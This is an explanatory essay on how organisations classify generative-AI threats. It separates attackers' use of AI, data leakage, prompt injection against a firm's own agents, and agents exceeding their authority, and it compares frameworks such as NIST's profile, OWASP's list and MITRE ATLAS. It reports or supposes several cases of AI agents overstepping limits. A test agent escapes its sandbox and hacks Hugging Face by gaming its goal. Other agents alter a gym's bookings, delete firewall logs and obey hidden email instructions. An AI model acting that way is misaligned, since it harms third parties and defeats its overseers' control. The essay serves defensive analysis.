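# Category errors in how organisations threat-model generative AI

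## Threat modelling and the four roles AI can play in a threat

Threat modelling is a structured way of working out what needs protecting, who or what could harm it, how that could happen, and what to do in response. Software engineers developed the practice for products they were designing, and security teams now apply it to whole organisations.

Generative AI can play four roles in a threat. An attacker can use it as a tool. Staff can leak data through it. Outsiders can manipulate the AI that the organisation runs, and that same AI can take unauthorised actions with no outsider involved. A security team that records all four as a single "AI risk" is likely to look for a single remedy, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other three.

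### The vocabulary of threat modelling

In an accountancy firm with 800 staff, the client files are an asset, meaning something worth protecting. A fraudster who wants them is an adversary. The firm's public email address is an entry point, a place where an outsider can get something in. A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or control passes between parties whom the organisation trusts to different degrees. One runs between the internet and the firm's mail server, and another between the folders every employee can open and those only partners can. A control is any measure against a threat, such as a spam filter or a rule that two people must approve each payment.

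Much current threat modelling uses four questions that the security consultant Adam Shostack worked out between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains their exact wording. The first is "What are we working on?", which teams often answer with a data flow diagram showing where information enters, is stored and leaves. It says "working on" because "building" would bring in every finished part of the system, where changes cost most. The second, "What can go wrong?", is worded plainly so that both executives and engineers can answer it without arguing over what counts as a threat. The third, "What are we going to do about it?", allows four responses: mitigate the threat, eliminate it by removing the feature that creates it, accept it, or transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer. The last, "Did we do a good job?", covers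 both whether the exercise worked and whether it was worth the effort.

Practitioners differ on whether a threat needs an adversary. *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, from the consultancy Shostack + Associates, describes the work as identifying the attacks that malicious actors can use. That description excludes half of the AI threats above, such as an employee pasting a client's accounts into a chatbot, because they involve no attacker. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, an article for Microsoft's product teams, defined a threat more broadly, as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on a system's resources. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* applies a similarly broad definition to AI. It has teams ask who the adversary is, what that adversary wants and how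 the system could help, and then consider accidents. The broader definition is better for AI, and Shostack's second question, "What can go wrong?", already allows for it because it doesn't mention an attacker.

Kohnfelder and Garg also introduced STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (making unauthorised changes), repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unusable) and elevation of privilege (gaining access rights one should not have). Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* calls the article revolutionary because it was the first to structure the search for threats.

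STRIDE sorts threats by their effect on the system, so it is a poor guide to the part that AI played. Suppose a client's tax return reaches a stranger. This counts as information disclosure whether a fraudster stole a password with an AI-written email, a trainee pasted the return into a chatbot, or the firm's own software sent it out without being told to. The remedies for these three cases have little in common. Kohnfelder and Garg themselves found that some threats fitted the scheme badly. They placed two outside the six categories: "rogue administrators", who misuse full and legitimate access (more often through carelessness than malice), and "trust abuse", in which a product from a trusted supplier sends a user's data back to the vendor without the user's confirmation. They wrote that software alone could not fully deal with either, so customers would also need policies and procedures.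 Both closely resemble what AI now does inside organisations.

### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. In a chat assistant, the user types a request, called a prompt, and the model writes a response. The model has no access to the firm's client files on its own. With retrieval, search software finds relevant passages in the firm's files and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

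The model can therefore repeat anything the search turns up, so what it can disclose depends on whose permissions the search runs under. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the example of a model that compares financial records. The model must be able to read several users' data at once, even where the ordinary interface would show each user only their own.

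An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and permissions so that it can take actions as well as write text. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The paper distinguishes generative AI, which makes content for people to use or act on, from agents, which plan and act without waiting for a person. An agent can start from a loosely stated goal, such as minimising a server's downtime.

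The accountancy firm has both a chat assistant and an email agent. Staff use the assistant, which comes from an outside supplier, to draft letters and summarise documents. The agent reads inbound mail, searches the client files for whatever the sender seems to need, and sends replies. Accountants are meant to approve any tax figures before they go out, but the software doesn't enforce this. The agent reads text from anyone who emails the firm, can open every client's file, and can write to any address.

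The agent also creates a new trust boundary for the firm. Conventional software treats untrusted input as data, as Microsoft explains, but a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream, so outside text can steer it. An email that passes the spam filter crosses one boundary at the mail server and the new one when the agent's software copies it into the prompt.

### What a category error is

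The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake". In *Descartes' myth*, Ryle (1949) imagines a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, museums and offices, and then asks where the University is. The visitor has mistaken the University for another institution of the same sort, when it is the way those institutions are organised. Ryle used the example to argue against treating the mind as a second thing alongside the body. Philosophers still have no settled definition of the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* finds typical dictionary definitions either too vague to be useful or incorrect, and relies instead on examples such as "The number two is blue".

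In threat modelling, the term has a looser, more practical meaning. A category error is putting a threat in a class whose usual controls do not act on its cause. Suppose the accountancy firm files AI-written fraud emails under "AI risk" and responds by restricting which chatbots its staff may use. The entry makes sense to everyone who reads it, but the restriction does not stop the emails.

Ryle's stricter sense does fit one common kind of list, in which "AI" appears as a fourth item after phishing, data leakage and insider misuse. An AI-written phishing email already belongs under phishing, and a leak through a chatbot under data leakage, so listing "AI" separately counts them twice. Ryle joked about much the same mistake in a shopper who claims to have bought a left glove, a right glove and a pair of gloves.

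Misclassifying a threat does the most harm when the remedy has to be specific. It matters less when the controls limit damage whatever the cause. For example, a rule that two people approve each payment works against a forged email whether a person or a machine wrote it, and good logs help to reconstruct almost any incident.

### The four roles and the questions that separate them

AI is the attacker's tool when an outsider uses it in an attack, whether or not the target uses AI. For example, a fraudster targeting the accountancy firm might use a language model to write an email in the managing partner's style, asking the payroll clerk for an urgent transfer.

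AI acts as a leakage channel when data passes through an AI service to someone not entitled to it, even without an attacker. For example, a trainee pastes a client's draft financial statements into a chat assistant while logged in to a personal account, and the supplier keeps a copy under terms the firm never agreed to.

An organisation's own AI is an attack surface when an outsider can manipulate it. For example, a stranger sends the firm an ordinary-looking query containing hidden instructions, and the firm's email agent follows them and attaches another client's tax return to its reply.

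The insider agent is the organisation's own AI agent exceeding what it was authorised to do, with no outsider directing it. For example, a manager tells the email agent to reduce unanswered queries to zero, and it sends clients tax figures that no accountant has approved.

Four questions tell these apart.

| Role | Is there an adversary? | Would the threat exist if the organisation used no AI? | Whose instructions is the AI following? | What crosses which trust boundary? |
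|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's tool | Yes, an outsider | Yes | The attacker's | A forged message or hostile code passes from the internet into the firm |
| Leakage channel | None needed | Not by this route | An employee's, as the employee meant them | Client data passes from the firm to a supplier, or from a restricted folder to a colleague |
| Attack surface | Yes, an outsider | No | The outsider's, hidden in text that the model reads | Hostile text passes from the internet into the prompt, and data or actions pass out under the firm's permissions |
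| Insider agent | No | No | The firm's own, carried further than the firm authorised | An unapproved action passes from the agent into the firm's records or out to a client |

The question about an adversary matters because adversaries adapt. A warning on the screen may stop most trainees from pasting in client data, but a fraudster who meets an obstacle will try another way round. Asking whether the threat would exist without AI picks out the attacker's tool: the firm could switch off the chat assistant and the email agent tomorrow, and the fraudster's message to the payroll clerk would arrive just the same. (Leaks in general are far older than chatbots, of course, so for the leakage channel the question concerns only this particular route.)

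To tell a leak from an overreaching agent, one also has to ask whether the AI followed its instructions. The trainee got the summary they wanted, and the harm came from where the text went. The manager wanted the queries answered properly, but the agent did something else. This test works only if the firm has decided what its agent may do, which is less common than it sounds. Microsoft advises teams to decide early which actions a system should never take. Without such a decision, "unauthorised" has no clear meaning, and the firm will be arguing about it after the event.

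The most practical of the four questions is what crosses which boundary, since the answer indicates where a control would have to sit. Software that inspects outgoing data might catch the trainee's paste, but it would not catch a forged email, because the email is incoming.

Some cases are still hard to classify. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious employee from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Security engineers call this a confused deputy: a trusted program that someone without its high permissions induces to use them on their behalf. Although the adversary is an employee, the case is closest to the attack surface role, because the employee had no authority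 to give the instructions. The agencies also describe an agent that an attacker has hijacked as an insider threat. That agent is also an attack surface if the test is whose instructions it follows.

nccdavid would give these distinctions less weight. The analysis recommends treating every language model as a potential threat actor and denying it anything that an attacker should not reach, whoever happens to be steering it. For access rights this is sound advice, and it acts on the hijacked agent and the overreaching one alike. It does not make the two interchangeable, though. A filter that looks for hidden instructions in email will find none when the trouble began with the manager's own request.

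### One event in two threat models

"All threat modeling is done from a perspective", as Shostack puts it, and the role AI plays depends on whose perspective that is. An incident in July 2026 illustrates this. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had broken into its production systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the whole operation. Within a week OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said the agent was its own. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that OpenAI had been testing its models' cyber security skills in an environment with limited internet access. The models found a way onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to help them meet the goal of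 the test.

For OpenAI this was an insider agent that pursued the company's instructions far beyond what it had authorised, but for Hugging Face it was an outside attack that used AI as a tool. A ban on AI at Hugging Face would not have prevented it. The question about an adversary has a strange answer here, because by OpenAI's account nobody there had set out to attack Hugging Face. The defenders could not have known that, and would have had to respond the same way if they had.

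News reports widely described the agent as having gone rogue or escaped. Shostack + Associates' *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* objects that the model never left OpenAI's servers and was running commands elsewhere, so it was the commands that crossed the boundary. The same commentary warns against reading human motives into such systems. Press reports said the agent left notes for future versions of itself, but these could as easily have been working notes to get round a limited memory. Likewise, "insider" refers to a position inside the organisation with the organisation's permissions, and implies no grudge or loyalty. The security professor Alan Woodward, quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), also rejected the word "rogue", because the agent did what OpenAI had asked of it, by cheating. Researchers call this specification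 gaming: meeting the letter of an assigned goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

The same split appears at a much smaller scale. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. For the user, this was an agent exceeding its authority, while for the gym it was an outsider's software tampering with its records. The directorate accordingly advised people who use agents to keep them to low-risk tasks and approve what they do, and organisations that develop online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate its users. A gym that followed only the advice for agent users would still have a vulnerable booking system.

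## The case for separation: how risk frameworks mix the four threats

The gym needed more than one kind of advice because things could go wrong in more than one way. The same reasoning supports separating the four roles for any organisation that uses AI or that attackers might target with it. A control works by interrupting the chain of events that leads to harm. Each role has its own chain, so a control that a firm buys for "AI risk" in general is likely to interrupt only one or two of them.

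### Why the cause of a threat matters

At the accountancy firm, payment fraud works when an email appears to come from the managing partner and the payroll clerk acts on it without checking. A phone call to the partner would stop it. The trainee leaks client data because a personal chatbot account is the quickest way to get a summary, and the firm can respond by blocking uploads or making its approved assistant easier to use. To hijack the email agent, a stranger must get hostile text into the model's input, and the agent must have access to something worth stealing. For the agent to send unapproved tax figures, it needs only a loosely worded goal and the ability to send them. The last two threats both depend on the agent's permissions, but the four otherwise have few causes in common.

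Different people have the power to stop each of the four threats. The finance director can insist on a phone call before any urgent transfer. Whoever buys the firm's software can negotiate what data the assistant's supplier keeps. Only the engineers who built the email agent can change what text reaches the model, and only the manager who set the agent's target can decide what the agent may do to meet it. If the firm appoints one of these people as its "AI risk owner", that person will probably lack the authority to deal with the other three threats.

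A merged class also distorts measurement. Suppose the firm expects the following losses (the figures are purely illustrative):

| Threat | Events a year | Loss per event | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written payment fraud | 0.5 | £80,000 | £40,000 |
| Client data pasted into a chatbot | 4 | £5,000 | £20,000 |
| Email agent hijacked | 0.1 | £200,000 | £20,000 |
| Email agent oversteps its authority | 0.4 | £50,000 | £20,000 |
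| All "AI incidents" | 5 | | £100,000 |

The firm then pays £20,000 a year for software that stops four out of five pastes. AI incidents fall from 5 a year to 1.8, a drop of 64%, and the board is pleased. But expected losses fall only from £100,000 to £84,000, so the software costs £4,000 a year more than it saves. The arithmetic is right, but the firm is counting all AI incidents together, and pastes are both the most common kind and the least expensive.

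The case for separating the threats is weaker for controls that limit damage whatever the cause, which is partly why the six agencies behind the Australian-led guidance on agents recommend handling agents within existing security practice. Not every list of threats needs to sort them by cause, since an insurer, for example, may care mostly about the size of the claim. Problems arise when a firm copies a list's headings into its risk register and chooses one control for each heading. It therefore matters which roles a framework puts under the same heading and what the headings were meant to do.

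### Secure, Defend and Thwart

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, which lists 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft also known as the Cyber AI Profile or IR 8596, adapts the framework to AI. It has three "focus areas". Secure covers the risks of bringing AI into an organisation, Defend covers using AI for cyber defence, and Thwart covers attacks that AI makes possible or more effective.

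Thwart closely matches the attacker's tool. Its examples include personalised phishing with faked audio and video, malware that AI has rewritten to escape detection, and agents that carry out several stages of an intrusion. Its intended readers rightly include organisations that use no AI.

The draft also contains some of the best evidence for separation. Megas and colleagues rate how urgent each outcome is within each focus area, from 1 (the most urgent) to 3. They rate keeping statements of risk tolerance up to date 1 under Thwart, because new AI-enabled attacks may require new limits, but 2 under Secure and Defend. They rate understanding and communicating the services that outsiders depend on 1 under Secure and Defend, but 3 under Thwart, where ordinary practice is enough. A firm with a single entry for AI would have to choose one rating for each outcome. Megas and colleagues call the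 exercise subjective, and the ratings are only informed opinion, but they do differ between threats.

The other three roles mostly fall under Secure, which covers the new and altered "attack surfaces" that come with adopting AI, including the AI systems, their supply chains, and the data they rely on. A short list of measures groups employee training with protecting AI from adversarial inputs and maintaining data quality. Training might have stopped the trainee, and protection from adversarial inputs might stop the stranger's email. Neither does much about a manager who tells an agent to reduce unanswered queries to zero.

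The insider agent can also fall under Defend, which lists automated incident response, including locking systems down, as a use of AI. If a security agent locked the whole payroll department out of its accounts because of a false alarm, that would be the same kind of failure as the email agent sending unapproved figures, but it would come under a different heading because the agent has a different job. For AI defences, Megas and colleagues recommend human checks and confidence thresholds to protect against manipulation by adversaries, gradual loss of accuracy, and made-up output. This advice also combines an outsider's attack with failures that need no outsider.

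NIST has a reasonable defence, because the profile's three focus areas are meant to overlap and to give an organisation several places to start. Barbara Cuthill, one of the profile's authors, said in NIST's announcement that they reflect how AI is "entering organizations' awareness in different ways", and that every organisation would eventually have to deal with all three. The 106 outcomes beneath them follow the stages of security work, from governing and identifying through to responding and recovering, and are not meant to sort threats by cause. NIST also asked reviewers whether separate versions for each focus area would be more useful.

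The December 2025 draft is still current. NIST had planned a fuller public draft for 2026, and its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session that April, mentions more than 1,400 comments. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists no newer draft and gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". Its name has changed because NIST now uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for what it previously called AI. The page keeps the three areas but describes them as "three sources of risk". This description is less apt than Cuthill's because it can lead readers to treat the areas as causes.

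### A "Misuse" class with three different causes

Huwyler's *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) mixes the roles more thoroughly. It divides AI threats into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and IP threat. Misuse covers the use of AI for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes" and has seven sub-threats, including prompt injection, deepfake generation and shadow AI (AI tools that staff use for work without the organisation's approval).

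AI plays a different role in each of those three sub-threats. A deepfake of the managing partner's voice is an attacker's tool, the firm's own AI is the attack surface for prompt injection, and the trainee's personal chatbot account is a leakage channel. All three count as misuse, but the person responsible is a fraudster in the first, a stranger giving instructions to the firm's software in the second, and an employee trying to get some work done in the third, so a single control for the domain would have to work on all three people.

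The leakage channel spans two domains, with shadow AI under misuse and leaks of personal and sensitive data under privacy. The trainee's paste could go in either, depending on whether the person filling in the register focuses on the unapproved account or the client's data.

Huwyler has no domain for an agent that exceeds its authority, even though the subtitle includes agentic AI in the scope. "Unreliable outputs" is the closest, since it covers failures "without external manipulation", but its sub-threats (invented facts, fabricated sources, faulty logic, bad summaries and unsafe content) all concern what a model writes. The email agent's failure was sending tax figures without approval, and those figures might be accurate.

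To test the scheme, Huwyler sorted 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Misuse accounted for 81 cases (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply chain for 7 (5%), leaving 9 across the other six domains. Every case fitted a domain, which Huwyler presents as validation. This is a weak test because a scheme with a single category for all AI problems would also cover every case. Complete coverage doesn't show whether the incidents in a domain have anything in common.

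The paper also contradicts itself about when the incidents happened and which failures are the most common. In the results, the 133 incidents date from late May to mid-November 2025, 81 of them (61%) are misuse, and biases are so rare that Huwyler suspects under-reporting. In the methods section, the incidents come from production systems between 2019 and 2025, and the most common failures are unreliable outputs and biases. The results deserve more trust because they come with counts, but a firm still couldn't plan around the 61% because Huwyler gives no breakdown by sub-threat. The 81 incidents could be mostly deepfakes, which a filter for prompt injection wouldn't stop.

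Huwyler's purpose was to help organisations translate technical descriptions of attacks into the amount of money boards need to set aside for losses. Each domain therefore maps to types of loss (confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputational), which feed a simulation of how often events happen and what they cost. Before estimating anything, the analyst has to turn the domain into a concrete scenario. In Huwyler's example, "Misuse" becomes an outsider using prompt injection through a programming interface. An analyst who does this for every sub-threat will get separate estimates, so the merged heading will do no harm.

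The misuse domain is a strange grouping even for pricing losses. Huwyler describes its impact as mainly reputational and legal. That may be true of disinformation, but a hijacked email agent that sends someone a tax return causes a loss of confidentiality, and a payroll fraud costs the firm cash. These losses differ in frequency and size, so anyone who runs the simulation on the whole domain will repeat the accountancy firm's mistake.

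### Lists written for people who build or attack AI systems

The OWASP Foundation, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, maintains a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition lists prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain vulnerabilities, data and model poisoning (tampering with a model or the data it learns from), improper output handling, excessive agency (giving a model more freedom to act than is safe), system prompt leakage, vector and embedding weaknesses, misinformation, and unbounded consumption (including attacks that exhaust a system's computing resources).

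The list mixes methods of attack, such as prompt injection, with results, such as sensitive information disclosure, and design features, such as excessive agency. All three apply to the same event when a stranger's email makes a firm's agent attach another client's tax return. Excessive agency also covers an agent that sends unapproved figures with no stranger involved, so the list doesn't separate the attack surface from the insider agent. Because the list is about applications, it also has no category for a fraudster who writes to a payroll clerk.

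The list is still useful. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it "invaluable as an operational checklist" but points out that it was never meant as a scholarly taxonomy. A developer going through the ten items before a launch doesn't need them to be mutually exclusive. It helps if two items both lead to the discovery that the agent can open every client's file. The list becomes misleading only when a security team treats it as a complete account of its AI threats.

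Zhang and colleagues divide the threats into content-level, model-level and agentic. In content-level threats, such as mass-produced phishing and impersonation, AI is largely the attacker's tool. Model-level and agentic threats are mostly attacks on AI systems, and the harm grows as models gain tools and permissions. None of the three categories explicitly includes an employee carelessly pasting data into an AI tool. The review still supports the general case for separation, because it ties the type of threat to the type of response. Security failures tend to lead to technical countermeasures, whereas harms to people and society depend more on platform policies, cooperation between institutions, and legislation, which are slower. Zhang and colleagues also find that defences designed for a model that only answers questions don't transfer cleanly to one that can act.

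MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's older catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques. Testers use it to plan simulated attacks. Huwyler objects that it concentrates on malicious intent and largely leaves out failures with no adversary, which often carry higher operational risk. That seems accurate, but it is hardly a fault in a catalogue of attacks. The draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) released for comment in November is also limited to attacks. It classifies them by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it includes a new index of attacks on agents. These distinctions could help someone defending the firm's email agent, but they don't apply to the trainee or the manager, because those cases involve no attacker.

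These catalogues use the narrower of the two definitions of a threat, which requires an adversary. Kohnfelder and Garg's broader definition, with its phrase "malicious or otherwise", would also have included threats that involve no adversary.

### A definition that does sort by cause

Three US government bodies have now written a definition for the insider agent that depends on who gave the instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action counts as uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" told the agent to take it. The definition therefore covers an agent that stretches its own operator's goal but not one that follows a stranger's hidden instructions.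 By OpenAI's account, the break-in at Hugging Face would qualify as a control incident at OpenAI.

The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although it may also apply to those that deploy them. An ordinary business, such as an accountancy firm, is unlikely to come across it. In the autumn of 2026, NIST had a clear definition of the insider agent in its advice to AI developers, but its draft profile for organisations in general had no heading for insider agents. The distinction may spread. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports the findings of a May meeting of more than 400 people, mentions cyberattacks on AI systems alongside harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". As a result, NIST plans to update its general guidance on responding to cyber incidents.

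Set against the four roles, the schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Attacker's tool | Leakage channel | Attack surface | Insider agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Thwart | Secure | Secure | Secure, or Defend if the agent does security work |
| Huwyler's nine domains | Misuse | Misuse or privacy | Misuse, adversarial, poisoning and others | No domain; unreliable outputs is nearest |
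| OWASP's top ten for language models | No category | Partly under sensitive information disclosure | Prompt injection, poisoning and most of the rest | Partly under excessive agency |
| MITRE ATLAS | Not its main subject | Largely outside its scope | Its main subject | Largely outside its scope |
| Zhang and colleagues' three levels | Content-level | No heading names it | Model-level and agentic | Partly under agentic |
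| NIST, NSA and CISA's control incident | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | The whole definition |

The frameworks cover attacks on AI in the most detail, probably because most were written by security researchers, who study attacks. The leakage channel and the insider agent, which need no attacker, usually share a heading with something else or are missing. A firm that wanted to cover all four threats would have to combine several frameworks, and some threats would then appear twice. The table compares only headings, so it can't show how many organisations copy them into their risk registers or what those organisations then buy.

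### Three techniques tried on one email system

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly what happens when people use such schemes. The researchers applied three AI threat-modelling techniques to a working system at a small or medium-sized company. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, looks up their records, and produces tailored market reports. It resembles the accountancy firm's email agent. Its design has 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows, and the researchers examined the four processes that involve a language model.

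They had searched the research literature in June 2025 and narrowed 337 candidate studies to eight, from which they chose three techniques that suited generative AI. The AI-as-a-Service framework goes through a system's data, models, environment and processes and lists STRIDE threats for each. ADMIn starts from three targets of attack: datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds AI components such as prompts to the usual data flow diagram, and its software suggests threats drawn from MITRE ATLAS and other collections.

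Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues scored the results against the OWASP top ten, nine of which applied to this system. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each found threats in four categories: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption. The AI-as-a-Service framework found three of those but missed prompt injection, a serious omission because the system reads emails from strangers. All three techniques missed supply chain vulnerabilities, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage and misinformation.

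As the separation argument would predict, the techniques did best on threats that begin with an attacker's input and found nothing under excessive agency, the category closest to the insider agent. Part of the reason is that a data flow diagram shows where an email goes after it arrives, but not what the manager authorised the agent to do with it. If that authority isn't recorded anywhere in the model, an analyst can't tell when the agent exceeds it.

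Seven members of the company's development team read the results and rated the three techniques, giving each its lowest marks for finding threats that arise from how people and the system interact. They considered prompt injection, poisoning and data disclosure the most valuable discoveries, and one respondent admitted that the team on its own would not have noticed data leaking through cloud services. These developers knew their system well and knew that it contained AI, but this general awareness had not been enough to reveal the individual threats.

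The experiment covered only one system, and the seven developers judged the techniques from a report without trying them. When the researchers weren't sure that a finding matched an OWASP category, they left the category blank, so some gaps may be smaller than they look. The OWASP list also has no category for AI as the attacker's tool, so a technique could have achieved a perfect score without anyone asking whether a fraudster might use AI to impersonate a customer.

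### What security professionals worry about

People who deal with the four roles don't worry about them equally, as they might if the roles were really one threat. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a September survey of 209 security professionals by O'Reilly, a technology publisher. Data leaking through commercial AI tools was a main concern for 49%, AI-generated phishing for about a quarter, and prompt injection for 11%. Yet phishing was the AI attack they met most often, with 55% having encountered it in the past year.

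Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. In a random sample of 209, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points on the 49% and about four on the 11%. The respondents may not be typical of security staff, though, and the ranking is a poor guide to which threat is most dangerous.

One reason is that worry depends on the defences already in place. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly suspects that people worry less about phishing because it is familiar, as staff are trained regularly and filters catch many of the emails. If so, the low figure reflects years of spending on phishing defences, and a firm that cut those defences because concern was low would soon be at greater risk from phishing.

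The threats also differ in how easy they are to see. The recipient of a phishing email can report it, but a successful prompt injection may look like an ordinary reply from the firm's agent. Loukides considers 11% too low, and points to research in which about one résumé in a hundred contained hidden text meant to manipulate AI. A survey average also combines organisations that screen job applications with AI, which have good reason to worry about prompt injection, with those that let no AI read outside text, which have little. Even the 55% is partly guesswork, because respondents can't have known for certain which phishing emails AI had written. According to Zhang and colleagues, people do little better than chance at telling a leading model's prose from a person's.

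The survey does support asking about each threat separately. A single question about "AI risk" would have hidden the gap between the 49% and the 11%. It would also have hidden that 17% of respondents whose organisations had a comprehensive AI policy described shadow AI use as widespread, compared with 35% of those whose organisations had a basic one. The policy may not be the cause, since organisations that write thorough policies are probably careful in other ways. But a rule about which tools staff may use could plausibly reduce pasting, while there is no reason to expect it to reduce incoming phishing emails.

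Two of the answers fit the four roles less well. Another 49% worried about colleagues relying on AI output nobody had checked. In that case no data has leaked, no outsider is involved, and the AI has done only what someone asked, but badly. Errors of this kind also made up 27% of Huwyler's incidents. Anyone who splits AI risk into the four roles will need to record such errors elsewhere, perhaps under quality control.

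The other answer concerns agents. Markovic reports that the respondents worried most about agents with excessive permissions or no obvious owner, followed by poor monitoring. Excessive permissions are a weakness that hijacked and overreaching agents share, so the answer doesn't show which of the two the respondents feared more.

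## The case for treating AI threats as ordinary security

Many security specialists think it hardly matters whether those respondents feared hijacked agents or overreaching ones, because either way the remedy is to remove excessive permissions. Organisations already know how to limit access, vet suppliers, keep logs and respond to incidents. These specialists think organisations should extend those practices to AI, and that a separate discipline of "AI security" would mostly get in the way.

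The fullest official statement of this view is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026. It was the Five Eyes allies' first guidance specifically on AI agents, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client briefing *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026).

### Why the six agencies want one framework

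The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners begin by noting that AI systems are IT systems. These systems run on software and hardware, operate over networks and exchange data with other services, so they face many of the usual threats. As organisations build AI into more of their work, the agencies write, "the distinction between AI and non-AI security risks increasingly disappears".

Established controls therefore carry over. An appendix lists the controls an organisation should have in place before it deploys any agent, which are much the same as those a security manager could list for a new payroll system. They include least privilege (giving a person or program only the access its task needs), access keys that expire when a job is complete, checks on other companies' software, and incident plans that staff test regularly.

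The agencies also want consistent governance. If the accountancy firm ran AI security as a separate programme, it would need a second access review, set of supplier checks and incident plan. Both access reviews would cover the email agent's mailbox, and each team might assume that the other had dealt with it.

Their remaining reason is that data flows constantly between AI and other systems, which makes AI risks hard to isolate. In one of their scenarios, a flaw in how several agents share work makes them replan the same tasks until the system is strained. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious outside tool, whose hidden instructions compromise another agent and expose sensitive data. The incident starts as a malfunction and becomes an attack. The four roles can still describe each step, but a risk register that allowed only one class per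 incident would omit most of what happened.

### Access problems that agents inherit

Security practitioners put the argument more bluntly, as in the title of Cosgrove (2026), *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*. An agent working through an employee's account can open whatever that employee can open, including folders that someone shared too widely years ago and forgot about. Ravi Ithal of Proofpoint similarly warns that companies are rushing to adopt AI assistants without realising that the assistants "inherit the same data hygiene issues" the companies already had.

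There is some evidence that many organisations don't review permissions before deploying AI tools. A study by the software company Syskit found that only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review (Poireault, 2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, says the most pressing threat to agent systems is people lending agents their own passwords and access keys. The agent's actions then look the same as the employee's in every log, so investigators can't tell them apart.

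If access is the main problem, the remedy is familiar too. Cisco Talos' *Agentic AI security* recommends giving agents the same roles as staff, so that a compromised agent exposes no more than a compromised user would. Lorica's *The model may not be your biggest risk* (2026) argues that a mediocre model with broad permissions to change things can be more dangerous than a better model with few such permissions.

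The six agencies wrote about agents that organisations build or run, so their guidance has little bearing on a fraudster's email to the payroll clerk. In TechRadar's *Why AI is accelerating old cyber risks, not creating new ones*, Ed Williams of the security company LevelBlue extends the argument to attackers who use AI. They still exploit unpatched systems, weak identity checks and excessive privileges, but they can find and use them faster. Williams's main worry is that a board that sees AI as an exceptional threat will be distracted by "AI-specific" products while the security team still has no complete list of the company's computers. He even treats prompt injection as an extension of old problems, such as checking a program's input.

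Several of these writers have a commercial interest. LevelBlue sells security services, Proofpoint and Cisco sell security products, and Syskit sells software for managing Microsoft 365. Companies that sell access controls benefit when customers see AI risk as an access problem, but those that sell filters for hostile prompts benefit when customers see it as something new, so the sellers' interests don't favour one side overall. The six agencies, which have nothing to sell, give much the same advice on access.

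### Five classes of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of agents into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural, and accountability.

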